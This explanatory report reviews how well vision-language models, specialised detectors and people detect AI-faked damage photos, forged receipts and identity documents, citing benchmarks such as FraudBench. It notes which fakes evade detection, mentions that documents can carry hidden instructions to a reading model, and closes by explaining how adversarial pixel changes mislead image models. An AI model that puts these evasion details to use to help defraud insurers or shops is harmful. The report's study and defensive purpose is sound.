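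Many of the disputes concern policy renewals, where misreading an aerial image can cost a homeowner all their cover. The Pennsylvania Insurance Department looked into such complaints in 2024, and its *Shapiro Administration Urges Insurers to Properly Use Aerial Imagery and Verify Damages* reports that the images often showed only discolouration, streaks or other cosmetic marks. The San Francisco Standard's *Roof wars* draws on interviews with more than 25 Californian homeowners who had lost their cover, and reports that insurers cited roof damage that didn't exist. These complaints show a recurring mistake, but they can't provide an error rate because they leave out undisputed decisions.

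Other states have set similar rules. PropertyCasualty360's *Kentucky bulletin regarding satellite and aerial imagery for nonrenewal, cancellation and denials* (2026) reports that in Kentucky, images must be dated within the last twelve months and streaks alone can't justify a denial. In August 2026 Vermont told insurers to inspect a property on site when aerial images are inconclusive, according to AAIS's *Vermont Issues Bulletin Regarding Aerial Imagery* (2026). On-site inspections cost more than photographs, but they can determine whether a mark is a stain or a hole.

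### What can a scan before and after prove?

UVeye also promotes its scanners as an answer to insurance fraud in *A new wave of vehicle insurance fraud fueled by generative AI* (Hever and Orr, 2025). Hever, the company's chief executive, and Orr argue that software for detecting generated images misses some fakes and flags some genuine pictures, while fraudsters keep adapting to it. They conclude that insurers should rely less on claimants' photographs and more on inspecting the car itself.

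Hever and Orr propose three layers of protection: a trusted third party oversees the process, a scanner photographs the car from many positions, including underneath, and the system embeds an encrypted fingerprint in the scan data. Software then estimates the damage, compares it with the claim and flags any mismatch as possible fraud. They report that a pilot sped up claims handling and improved identification of older damage.

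Scanning the car is a good defense against generated images. A claimant can add a dent to a photograph in seconds, but the scanned car still won't have one. Scanning also makes it hard to leave out part of the car or send a picture of someone else's.

Comparing scans is weaker evidence of how the damage happened. Suppose a scan in March shows an undamaged door and a scan in September shows a dent. If both scans are accurate, the dent appeared in between, but they don't show on which day, what hit the door or whether the owner did it on purpose. If the owner bought the insurance in June, the scans also can't establish that the car was insured when the dent appeared. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) suggests a similar comparison for buildings, to separate existing deterioration from new damage, and it would have the same limits. Weather records could help show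 when and how hail damage happened, but there is usually no such record for a dented door.

Comparing two scans of a car proves more when they are taken close together. Rental companies can scan a car twice within days, but an insurer needs the car to have passed through a scanner shortly before the accident. This may become more common. Used Car News' *Vehicle Intelligence Platform Expands* reports that UVeye has more than 1,000 systems and scans over 3.5 million vehicles a month, and Carscoops reports that a Michigan dealer group plans free scans at 43 dealerships. Even at Sixt, though, the comparison depends on whether the pick-up branch has a scanner. A badly wrecked car also can't drive through a scanner after the accident.

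An error in the first scan can also make old damage look new. The scanner misses a scratch at pick-up and finds it on return, which The Points Guy, a travel website, identifies as a frequent cause of false charges. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each scan finds 90% of scratches and that the errors are independent. The chance that a given old scratch looks new is then 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. For a car with five old scratches, the chance that at least one looks new is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. Real errors won't be fully independent, since a faint scratch is hard to see both times, but each old scratch on a used car is another chance for this error. Someone can catch most of these errors by checking the same spot in the earlier picture before sending a bill.

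The encrypted fingerprint addresses a different risk, that somebody alters the scan afterwards. It wouldn't have helped the two Sixt customers because, as far as anyone has reported, their pictures were unaltered photographs of the right cars, and Sixt had used the scan from the wrong end of the rental.

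## Can models recognise damage that was faked with an image generator?

When a buyer says a lamp is broken but keeps it, the shop has to judge from a photograph whether the damage is real. Yan and colleagues released *FraudBench* in May 2026 to measure how well vision-language models make that judgement when an image generator has added the damage.

### How the researchers faked the damage

The photographs in *FraudBench* come from Amazon product reviews, travel reviews on Trip.com, food complaints on the delivery service GrabFood, and everyday pictures the researchers took. They make up 822 reviews in 29 categories. Human annotators, with some help from a vision-language model, identified 1,012 photographs of genuine damage and 988 of undamaged items.

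The researchers then gave each undamaged photograph, with its own prompt, to six image generators: OpenAI's GPT Image 2, xAI's Grok Imagine, Google's Nano Banana 2, and Alibaba's Wan2.7-Image, Qwen-Image-2.0 and Qwen-Image-Edit. This produced 5,928 pictures of false damage (988 photographs × 6 generators), and people checked their quality. Every generator received the same photographs, so differences in subject don't explain why some generators' fakes are detected more often than others'.

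The test set consists of the 5,928 fakes and the 1,012 photographs of genuine damage. It leaves out the undamaged originals, so every picture shows damage and a model has to tell real damage from fake to score well.

One weakness of this design is that the genuine and faked pictures show different objects and have passed through different software, which may have left compression differences unrelated to the damage. *VendorBench-100* cites earlier research in which such differences inflated detection scores. If that happened here, it probably helped the specialised detectors more than the vision-language models, because the detectors are trained to find faint patterns in pixels.

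### The models passed nearly everything

Yan and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models on single images without any review text. On average, the models accepted 94.7% of the genuine photographs but detected only 19.7% of the fakes.

Detection depended heavily on the generator. On average, models detected 35.1% of the images from Qwen-Image-Edit, the easiest to detect, and 8.0% of those from GPT Image 2, the hardest. The same models also flagged 5.3% of the genuine photographs, so they were only slightly more likely to flag a GPT Image 2 picture than a photograph of real damage.

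The table gives results for the human participants, the best specialised detector and two of the models. The mean detection rate is the average over all six generators.

| | Detection, GPT Image 2 | Detection, Qwen-Image-Edit | Mean detection | Genuine-pass rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% | 69.2% | 36.6% | 98.2% | 0.674 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.0% | 28.5% | 12.2% | 99.4% | 0.558 |
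| ForgeLens, best specialised detector | 96.7% | 98.9% | 85.1% | 95.7% | 0.904 |
| Human participants | 42.0% | 70.9% | 57.9% | 79.3% | 0.686 |

Gemini 3 Flash had the highest balanced accuracy of the 11 models, almost the same as that of the human participants. The people caught more fakes, but they also wrongly rejected about one genuine photograph in five, while Gemini 3 Flash rejected fewer than one in fifty. A shop that replaced its staff with this model would therefore reject far fewer genuine claims but pay more false ones.

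Yan and colleagues compare the detection rates with the 50% that guessing would achieve. This makes the models look worse than they are, because guessing would also reject half of the genuine photographs. By balanced accuracy, all 11 models beat guessing, though some only just. Alibaba's QVQ-Max scored 0.510, because it flagged 30% of the fakes and 28% of the genuine photographs. Qwen3-VL-Plus, also from Alibaba, accepted 99.7% of the genuine photographs but detected only 0.2% of the GPT Image 2 fakes, about two out of 988.

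Models don't seem to recognise pictures from their own developer's generator. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini did worst on pictures from OpenAI's generator. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Pro detected only 7% of the pictures from Google's strongest generator.

### Specialised detectors can fail the other way

*FraudBench* also tests four specialised detectors, each in two versions trained on different images. Their results vary much more than those of the vision-language models. One version of a detector called Effort flagged 85% of the fakes but also 95% of the genuine photographs, so a shop that relied on it would accuse nearly every customer with a real complaint. The other version flagged 74% of the fakes and only 15% of the genuine photographs.

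ForgeLens did far better than any vision-language model, with a balanced accuracy of 0.904. But it caught only 16% of the pictures from one of the six generators, and a submitter can choose which generator to use. A shop that chose a detector without testing it could also have ended up with any of the eight versions, whose average balanced accuracy is 0.70, not much above Gemini 3 Flash or the human participants.

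Tan and colleagues had even less success with three older detectors. All three accepted at least 97.5% of the real photographs, but the best detected 9% of the 1,200 synthetic images and one detected none. The two studies also used different generators and different types of fake. Tan and colleagues generated whole pictures from text descriptions, while Yan and colleagues started from existing photographs. A detector's score on one collection is a poor guide to its score on another.

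A detector may mistake photographs of real damage for generated images, because mould, rust and shattered glass have complex textures. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026), a detector called PGC labelled 80.6% of the real images in the texture category as generated. It tended to make this mistake when the texture was complex or part of the image was degraded. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same thing happens with refund photographs.

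Another problem is that the fake damage may cover only a small part of the picture. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) uses 30,000 matched sets of real and edited images, in which the typical edit covers about 4% of the picture. It argues that detectors rely much more on traces that the editing software leaves across the whole image than on the edited part. Such a detector can give the right answer without finding the fake damage, and a shop would then have little evidence to show a customer when explaining a refusal.

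*FraudBench* tests detectors from academic research, but many insurers buy commercial services, which may be better. *VendorBench-100* compares 36 tools on 100 difficult images. Its five commercial services had the best typical score, ahead of the seven vision-language models and most of the 24 open-source detectors. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in SYNCRED-Bench, a set of 600 generated misinformation images. With false alarms held to 5%, commercial services detected 57.6% of the fakes, 15 vision-language models averaged 10.5%, and open-source detectors stayed below 5%. Neither collection focuses on damage, so these figures are better evidence for the ranking than for the detection rate to expect on insurance claims.

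*VendorBench-100* also shows that some detectors separate fake images from real ones better than their verdicts suggest. A detector usually gives each image a score and calls it fake if the score is above 0.5. Several detectors gave most fakes higher scores than most real images, but 0.5 was the wrong threshold for them. A buyer could improve such a detector at little cost by running it on photographs from customers known to be honest and adjusting the threshold based on the results.

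### People are suspicious of the wrong pictures

Human review is the usual fallback when software gives no clear result. Tan and colleagues showed each of 136 people without forensic training ten real and ten synthetic evidence photographs. They detected 65% of the fakes and accepted 64% of the real photographs. For car damage, they detected 72% of the fakes but also rejected 38% of the real photographs.

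Looking longer didn't help. Participants were right 72% of the time on their fastest fifth of answers, which typically took 12 seconds, and 61% of the time on the slowest fifth, which typically took two minutes. This is probably because people spend longer on difficult pictures and still can't work them out. Participants also didn't improve over the 20 pictures.

Experience with damage may not help much either. *Accidents that never happened* (2025), a report by the actuarial consulting firm Milliman, found that experienced professionals were right only about half the time on manipulated photographs of vehicle damage, which is no better than guessing. They may have mostly missed fakes or mostly doubted real photographs. The result is still plausible, because claims handlers learn what real dents look like and a good generator produces dents that look real. Milliman also had mixed results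 with off-the-shelf detection tools, and warns that many online ones require insurers to upload sensitive customer data.

*Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that an investigations director at a British loss adjuster, a firm that assesses claims for insurers, is worried about false accusations, in which real footage is dismissed as AI-generated. This is one professional's view and the article gives no rate, but the concern fits the human results in both experiments.

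People and models tend to make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues recorded which images each rater got right and calculated the correlations between raters, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that two raters succeed and fail on exactly the same images. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 between the four vision-language models, and from 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. Because the models often fail on the same images, adding a second model helps less than one might hope. All four models missed 39% of the synthetic images, compared with about 10% if their errors had been independent.

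A person corrected a mistaken majority of the models on 19% of images, and the models corrected a mistaken human majority on 10%. Both groups were wrong on another 15%, so combining their votes would not correct those errors.

### Cracks, dented boxes and second photographs

Some kinds of fake damage are easier for models to spot than others. In *FraudBench*, the models detected roughly 25% to 30% of fakes that showed something cracked, leaking or shattered, but only 12% to 14% of those that showed damaged packaging or a bent or warped item. Several models detected almost none of the faked packaging damage. This may be because a crumpled box needs much less fine detail than shattered glass, so the generator has fewer chances to make a visible mistake. The low detection rate for packaging could be a problem for shops, since a crushed parcel is an ordinary complaint that few employees would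 question.

Asking for more photographs helps models recognise faked damage. Gemini 3 Flash's balanced accuracy rose from 0.720 to 0.823 when it received several images instead of one along with the review text. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model can then compare the lighting, the viewpoint and the appearance of the damage across pictures.

The gain may also come from the model having more chances to notice a fake. With a single image and no text, Gemini 3 Flash detected 36.6% of fakes and accepted 98.2% of genuine photographs. Suppose a claim has two photographs, the model's errors on them are independent, and the shop rejects the claim if the model flags either one. The detection rate would then be 1 − 0.634², or about 60%, and the genuine-pass rate 0.982², or about 96%. Balanced accuracy would be 0.78, or 0.85 with three photographs. Real errors won't be fully independent, but much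 of the reported gain could arise even if the model never compares the pictures.

The distinction affects how long the gain will last. Each photograph had its own prompt, so the false damage may not match from one picture to the next. A submitter who made the damage match would remove the clue that comes from comparing pictures, but the model would still have extra chances to spot a fake.

Yan and colleagues report that adding the review text improved scores by only 0.005, and they conclude that models struggle to connect what a customer writes with what the picture shows. Gemini 3 Flash's single-image score rose more, from 0.674 without the text to 0.720 with it, so the 0.005 is probably an average over models or comes from another setting. Either way, the review text is a weak check, because a person who fakes a photograph can also write a review to match.

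### Why can a model describe damage and miss that it is false?

Describing a dent is a different task from deciding whether an image generator made it. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after further training on labelled photographs of car damage, classified the damage about as well as traditional image models. That training rewards a model for recognising the features of a dent. A convincing fake has the same features, so a model can get better at describing damage without getting better at detecting fakes. Researchers have proposed several more specific explanations and tested some of them.

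**Some image encoders evidently keep the traces of generation.** The encoder turns pixels into visual tokens, so if it lost these traces, no later reasoning could recover them. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) partially tests this by training only a very simple classifier on the output of existing, unchanged encoders. With the encoder OpenCLIP, the average score across nine generators was 86.3, against 87.1 for ARA, a specialised detector. The encoders inside commercial models may differ, but in models whose encoders keep the traces, the failure seems to come later, when the language model uses the visual tokens.

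**The models might detect more signs of fakery than their verdicts show.** To test this, Tan and colleagues combined each verdict with the model's confidence rating into a single score for how synthetic the image looked, then measured how often a synthetic image scored higher than a real one. Guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 81%, Gemini 3 Pro 78% and GPT-5.1 75%, compared with 69% for people. Only Qwen3-VL did worse than people, at 61%. So three of the four models ranked the images better than people did, but they labelled an image synthetic only when the signs were very strong.

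This is good evidence that caution explains part of the failure, but caution can't explain all of it. Yang and colleagues compared their models at a fixed 5% false-alarm rate, which removes the effect of caution, and the average detection rate was still only 10.5%. Their images contained realistic text and layouts, so caution may matter more for photographs of damage.

The confidence ratings are hard to use. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time when it rated its confidence 5 out of 7, but only 29% of the time at 7. This is partly because six of every seven test images were synthetic, so a confident verdict of "real" was usually wrong. Such a verdict would usually be right in a shop where most customers are honest. But the shop still couldn't rely on them to pick out doubtful cases, because nearly all the ratings were 6 or 7.

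**Developers might not have trained the models to recognise faked damage.** Tan and colleagues suggest that training penalises a model for confidently calling a real image fake and includes few pictures from the newest generators. Only the developers could confirm that. In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can teach a model to detect AI edits. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, produce several answers for each image, each with its reasoning, a verdict and a box around any edited area. They then trained the model to favour the answers that earned the most reward.

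The reward for a correct verdict of "authentic" is a fixed number, w. The reward for correctly flagging an edited image is the overlap between the model's box and the true one, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A wrong verdict earns nothing. This rule determines how cautious the model should become. If p is the chance that an image is edited and v is the overlap the model can expect, flagging earns p × v on average and passing earns (1 − p) × w. Flagging pays only when

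p > w / (w + v).

With an expected overlap of 0.5 and w set to 1, the model should flag an image only if the chance of an edit is above two thirds. With w at 0.1, the chance need only be above one sixth. The trainers' choice of w can therefore make the same model flag images rarely or often.

The trained model had the highest accuracy on all four test sets, ahead of specialised detectors trained on more detailed labels. So small vision-language models can learn to find edits. However, the test sets contain edits from older generators, so it's unclear whether the same training would work on GPT Image 2.

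**The models might look at the wrong things.** *HEDGE* (2026) argues that language models tend to rely on the meaning of a scene, which they can get wrong, and neglect forensic evidence in the pixels. The paper builds a different kind of detector and doesn't test this claim. The explanations Tan and colleagues collected don't fit the claim very well. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast served beside freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it because nobody would plate burnt food that way. All four models called it real, and GPT-5.1 cited natural textures and lighting. Here the models would have done better to pay more attention to the meaning of the scene. But their written reasons may not describe how they reached the verdict, so the question is still open.

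### Newer models and forensic tools

*FraudBench* included only one model from OpenAI, GPT-5.4 mini, and one from Google, Gemini 3 Flash, both smaller or faster versions, and none from Anthropic. Stronger models have appeared since, including GPT-6 Astra, which did best in *RealityBench*. They may detect more fakes, but that isn't safe to assume, because in the experiment by Tan and colleagues the larger Gemini 3 Pro detected 54% of the synthetic images and the faster Gemini 3 Flash detected 58%.

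The generators have improved too. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026), a comparison of image editors, already includes versions of GPT-Image-2.5, the successor to the generator whose images were hardest to detect in *FraudBench*. The published detection rates date from spring 2026, and detection could have become easier or harder since then.

A more promising change is to give a model forensic tools. *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection* (2026) trains a model to run such tools and reason from their output. Li, Bongini and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Agentic Forensics*, use existing models without further training, in three stages:

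- Seven specialised detectors examine the picture. Between them they cover wholly generated images, altered faces, two kinds of generated edits, and material pasted or copied within a picture.
- A vision-language model reviews each detector's result, with a short description of what that detector is for. It discards results that don't apply, such as a face detector's score for a picture without a face.
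- Another vision-language model looks at the picture and the remaining results, settles any conflicts and gives a verdict. It also names the detector that decided the matter.

This arrangement reversed the usual failure. Every version that Li and colleagues tried caught nearly all the manipulated images, but it was hard to avoid rejecting authentic ones. Simply combining the detectors produced severe false-alarm rates, because each detector adds its own errors. For example, if one flag is enough to reject a claim, and each of seven detectors independently flags 5% of genuine images, the shop would reject 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, of honest customers' claims.

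Discarding irrelevant results and warning the final model about the detectors' limits both reduced the false alarms. The choice of final model mattered most, and a stronger model did much better, especially on images unlike those the detectors were trained on. This is the best available reason to expect newer models to help. They may be no better at detecting fakes themselves, but they seem better at choosing which detector to rely on. Li and colleagues used general collections of manipulated images, so the system still needs to be tested on refund photographs. They also assumed that each picture contains only one kind of manipulation, but a fraudulent claim could combine several.

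Other researchers have added information from outside the picture. In *Evi-VN*, Tao, Wu and Jiang (2026) test a system that normally detects fraud, including in refund claims, from the links between accounts, products and claims. It adds evidence from images, text and behaviour only in cases it estimates the links can't settle. This worked better than the links alone for every kind of fraud they tested. For refunds they drew on *FraudBench*, whose fakes were made by researchers from ordinary reviewers' photographs. The links between those reviewers can't show how real refund fraudsters are connected, so the benefit for an actual shop could be larger or smaller.

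## Can models recognise a forged or generated document?

Expense claims, loan applications and many insurance claims depend on documents as well as photographs. Changing one digit can change what a document proves. An auditor can check much of a document by reading it.

A tool that catches one kind of expense fraud may be useless against others. Suppose employees claim back the cost of client dinners by sending a photograph of the receipt to their employer's expense software. An employee who paid £48 could edit the photograph so that the total reads £98. An employee who never had the dinner could use an image generator to make a £48 receipt, or send a genuine receipt from a friend's dinner.

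### One altered number

The altered total takes up a tiny part of the picture, so the size of the image the model receives matters a lot. *Detecting Text Manipulation in Images using Vision Language Models* (Vidit, Korshunov and colleagues, 2025) measured this. Its main test used 362 invented identity cards, printed on plastic and photographed. In half of the 1,572 test images, a text-editing model had changed some of the words or dates after the card was photographed.

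OpenAI's GPT-4o can process images at a low or a high resolution. The low setting costs less and uses images whose longest side is 512 pixels. At that setting, the model's published F1 scores imply that it detected about 34% of the altered cards and wrongly rejected 3% of the genuine ones. At the high setting, it detected about 92% but wrongly rejected 22%.

When the prompt didn't explain that the cards were invented designs, GPT-4o labelled every card as manipulated. The open models did worse than GPT-4o even with the full explanation. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an average F1 score of 0.56 on the cards, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4o at the high setting.

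GPT-4o did far worse on *AIForge-Doc* (2026), a collection of real receipts and forms in which an AI tool has changed one number. The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.509. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine image, so guessing gives 0.5. TruFor, a specialised detector, reached 0.751, compared with 0.96 on a standard set of manipulated photographs.

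The quality of the editing probably explains much of the gap between GPT-4o's two results. The altered text on the identity cards mostly had jagged edges, whereas *AIForge-Doc* used forgeries made with the commercial generators Gemini 2.5 and Ideogram v2. Scam AI, which publishes *AIForge-Doc*, sells detectors, so it has an interest in showing that other tools fail. People don't seem to do better on such edits. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a study of more than 3,000 documents altered with GPT Image 2, in which participants correctly identified the fakes 50.1% of the time.

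A model that flags a receipt as forged may still fail to find the altered text. In *Agentic Tool-Augmented Reasoning for Explainable Image Forgery Detection*, GPT-5.4 scored 0.027 out of 1 at marking the altered text in T-SROIE, a set of forged receipts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.022. *DocShield* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro called 99.9% of the T-SROIE receipts forged, but the areas it marked barely overlapped the real edits.

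The test behind that 99.9% apparently contained no genuine receipts. If every image is forged, a model with accuracy a has an F1 score of 2a / (1 + a), and the published scores of all eight models fit this formula. A model that called everything forged would have scored 100% on such a test, so the 99.9% isn't evidence of skill.

### A receipt for a dinner that never happened

Specialised detectors have more to examine in a wholly generated receipt than in one with a single altered number, but they are worse at recognising generated documents than other generated pictures. They are trained mostly on photographs of ordinary scenes. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the AIGDoc dataset, showed this gap with a matched comparison of 545 photographs of documents, including books, receipts and tickets, and 545 photographs of ordinary scenes. The researchers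 redrew every photograph with the same generators and settings, and saved all the results in the same format.

The test covered six specialised detectors and no vision-language models. Their mean AUC was about 77% on ordinary scenes and 70% on documents, a drop of 7.15 points. Two of the weaker detectors account for about two thirds of that drop, but the best ones also did worse on documents. With thresholds set so that each detector accepted 95% of genuine images, B-Free's detection rate was 65.3% on ordinary scenes and 51.5% on documents. DDA, the strongest of the six, fell from 72.7% to 59.4%.

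Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the blank areas in documents. A plain background offers few clues to how a picture was made, while the sharp edges of letters are more likely to show a generator's mistakes. To test this, they cut regions with different amounts of text out of 300 documents and their generated versions. DDA detected 44.6% of the generated regions without text and 63.1% of those with the most text. Three of the other four detectors also improved steadily or almost steadily as the amount of text increased, and one didn't improve. Many detectors examine only the centre of a picture, which may be the emptiest part of a receipt. When the researchers had their own detector examine the densest text instead, its accuracy on a larger test rose from 69.5% to 79.1%. Training the detector on documents raised its accuracy to 85.3%.

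*TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite, that most detectors become less accurate as the amount of text grows. The two findings are compatible, because the right threshold also depends on the amount of text. To accept 95% of genuine regions, B-Free needed a threshold of 0.78 for regions with no text and 0.21 for those with the most text. At the usual 0.5, it would reject too many genuine blank regions and miss generated text that a lower threshold would catch. An employer that set one threshold for all documents would therefore get different error rates for a short receipt and a crowded invoice.

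Most of these detectors fail on documents from the newest generators. The larger AIGDoc test has equal numbers of genuine and generated images, so guessing gives 50%. On documents from GPT Image 2, eight of the nine existing detectors scored between 47% and 52%. When Google's Nano Banana 2 edited a sensitive field in a photographed document, none of the nine scored above 55%. The detectors did no better when the model edited documents that had never been on paper, which matters to employers because so many receipts now arrive by email.

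*TextFake* also tests vision-language models, using 10,000 genuine and 10,000 generated images full of text, such as screenshots, news pages and documents. Das, Pavan Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) ran a smaller test with identity cards in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*. They generated 140 false cards, printed them on plastic and photographed each with four devices, then added 136 photographs of genuine documents. The table gives both tests' results, with balanced accuracy calculated from the two rates.

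| Test | Model | Detection rate | Genuine-pass rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-heavy images | GPT-5.4 | 37.8% | 97.4% | 0.68 |
| Text-heavy images | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9% | 98.8% | 0.75 |
| Text-heavy images | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.1% | 93.4% | 0.74 |
| Identity cards | GPT-5 | 62.9% | 94.1% | 0.78 |
| Identity cards | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.7% | 82.4% | 0.79 |
| Identity cards | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.3% | 97.1% | 0.83 |

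As with faked damage, the models accept most genuine images and miss many fakes. They do better here than most did in *FraudBench*, perhaps because the generator made the whole image rather than just a crack. Text also makes the task harder for them. GPT-5.4 detected 93.3% of GPT Image 2's pictures of everyday scenes, but only 37.8% of its text-heavy ones. All three models in *TextFake* were 12 to 13 percentage points more accurate on pictures of paper than on screenshots, which helps with expense claims.

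An identity check usually needs to miss very few fakes, and the models can't do that without rejecting many honest people. Das and colleagues used each model's stated confidence to set a stricter threshold. To miss only 1% of the false cards, GPT-5 would have to reject 78% of the genuine ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to reject all of them. The specialised detectors in the same test did no better, and three of the five rejected more than 60% of genuine cards at their normal settings. False cards are in demand, and Das and colleagues cite an underground service, OnlyFake, that sold more than 10,000 generated identity documents for roughly $15 each before the police arrested its operator.

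All of these results come from models that already have successors, so they don't show how well the newest ones recognise a generated document.

### Does the receipt add up?

The receipt with the altered total still lists £40 for food and £8 for tax, which don't add up to £98. A detector that looks only for traces of editing misses this, but a vision-language model can read the numbers and do the sum. It can also check whether the tax rate was in force on that date, whether the address matches the restaurant, and whether the employee's hotel bill puts them in the same city. On one of the Idiap cards, GPT-4o pointed out that the expiry date (1977) was earlier than the holder's date of birth (1991). Reading a document also exposes the model to any instructions hidden in it.

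Zeng and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, trained a small open model to combine this kind of reading with a search for visual flaws. Their system, DocShield, works in six stages:

1. It reads the text and works out what kind of document it has.
2. It looks for visual flaws, such as mismatched fonts or lighting.
3. It looks for contradictions in the text.
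4. It compares the two sets of findings and discards weak ones that nothing else supports.
5. It marks the suspicious text.
6. It writes a report with a verdict and reasons.

In one example, the statistics on a baseball card looked untouched, but the card gave a batting average of .381 for 135 hits in 480 attempts. The correct average is .281.

The main test uses part of RealText-V1, a set of 5,397 images that the researchers assembled from public collections. DocShield's verdicts were right 91.4% of the time, compared with 81.5% for GPT-4o and 78.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Searching for contradictions seems to help more than searching for visual flaws. Without the search for contradictions, DocShield's F1 score for detection fell from 93.2% to 81.2%, and without the search for visual flaws it fell to 88.7%. These results may overstate how much looking for contradictions would help against a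 real fraudster, because people who build test collections have little reason to keep the altered figures consistent.

DocShield has had only a limited test on unseen forgeries. It was right on 91.2% of images in T-IC13, a collection it hadn't trained on, and GPT-4o was right on 85.7%. T-IC13 dates from 2022 and shows altered text in everyday scenes, not documents, and its makers weren't trying to fool DocShield. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that DocShield misses flawless forgeries whose contents are consistent.

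Experienced human reviewers also depend on contradictions and overlook most of them. For *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI coding agents to replace the holder's name, address and identifying numbers in 47 genuine bank statements, payslips, tax forms and similar files, creating 134 files for three fictitious loan applicants. The researchers, some of whom work for Scam AI, knew that this had left some numbers inconsistent and didn't correct them. Three people who had worked in lending each reviewed one applicant's files without being told that anything was false.

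Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements mentioned something the forgery had changed, and all 14 concerned mismatched numbers. They noticed a problem in 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves and in 5 of the 78 that only contradicted another file. They noticed nothing relevant in the 31 files without a contradiction. They also thought seven savings statements looked edited or inconsistent, but the genuine originals looked the same.

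The experiment used only three reviewers, too few to represent a profession, and the packages contained no genuine files, so it can't show how often such reviewers doubt honest applicants. It does suggest that software could help most by comparing every account number across 40 or more files, which is tedious for a person but easy for a program once the numbers have been read correctly.

A language model can also write that program. In *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models*, Schmidberger, Eberhardinger and colleagues (2025) trained small models to turn a plain description of a rule into code for a document-checking system, using data from a German state police force. One existing rule checks that the issue date was a working day in the issuing country. An expert can read such a rule before anyone relies on it, which isn't possible with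 a model's internal judgement. This review is necessary because none of the trained models wrote more than 30% of the test rules exactly right.

Schmidberger and colleagues also warn that a document can break a rule and still be genuine. A restaurant may forget to print a discount, or the model may misread a 3 as an 8. An employer that rejected every receipt that failed a check would reject some honest claims.

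### Why a careful forger can pass

Every check on the receipt itself compares one thing the employee supplied with another. These checks can show that the dinner was possible, but not that it took place. A receipt for £98 with the right tax is just as consistent as the genuine one for £48. The same applies to a loan application if the applicant supplies every document, because the bank statement, payslip and tax form can all show the same false income. In the loan experiment, the forgeries could be detected only where their numbers were inconsistent, and a forger could use the same kind of software as a lender to find those mismatches before applying.

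ICAEW's *From dummy data to deepfakes* describes how image generators can produce receipts with real merchants' logos, plausible dates and valid tax numbers. Checking the tax number confirms only that the merchant exists. The sums are sometimes wrong, but a forger can usually correct them with minor edits.

Some professionals are less worried, including one in ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* who says they have yet to see an AI-generated receipt "that would genuinely fool me". This is weak evidence, because people don't notice the receipts that do fool them. Consistency checks still stop careless forgers, and if the employee paid by company card, the card record will show £48 even if the altered receipt adds up.

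### Somebody else's receipt

The friend's receipt is an unedited record of a real dinner, so it would pass even a perfect consistency check.

If the friend sent a picture and the employee photographed it on a screen, the photograph may still show signs of the screen. *Receipt Replay OOD* (2026) provides 497 ordinary photographs of receipts and 804 of receipts on phone and laptop screens, to test whether detectors can tell them apart. Even a perfect screen detector would have limited use here, because honest employees also photograph emailed receipts on their screens, and a friend can hand over the paper receipt instead. Photographing a screen can also hide other evidence. In *TextFake*, simulated screen patterns cut the accuracy of GAPL, the best detector, from 79% to 50%, no better than guessing.

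Comparing a receipt with other claims is more useful. The German police system requires each document's number to be unique in the database, and an employer could apply the same rule to receipt numbers. That would catch two employees who claimed for the same dinner. It wouldn't help if the friend worked elsewhere or never made a claim. For a dinner paid in cash, the employer could ask the restaurant to confirm the receipt, but the restaurant might confirm the meal without knowing who paid.

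## Can an image be altered so that the model sees something else?

An adversarial example only has to mislead software, whereas a forged receipt or a generated crack also has to look right to people. A customer could slightly alter a photograph of an intact phone so that the shop's model reports a cracked screen, even though a person would still see an intact one.

Researchers have known for more than a decade that an altered image can make a model see something else. *Adversarial AI in Insurance* (Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett, 2023) reproduces the best-known example. An image classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to notice.

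### How small changes add up

A computer stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. The attacker limits how far any of these numbers may change, so that the picture still looks much the same to people. Papers write the limit as a fraction because software usually rescales the numbers to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number in the picture at once, each by up to 8 in either direction on the original scale, or about 3% of the full range.

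A picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 of these numbers. Suppose changing each one shifts the encoder's output by one unit, either towards "cracked" or away from it. Random changes mostly cancel and typically leave a total shift of about 390 units, the square root of 150,000. If the attacker picks the right direction for every number, the total shift is 150,000 units. Real encoders don't add up pixels this simply, but this is roughly why chosen changes can have much more effect than noise of the same size.

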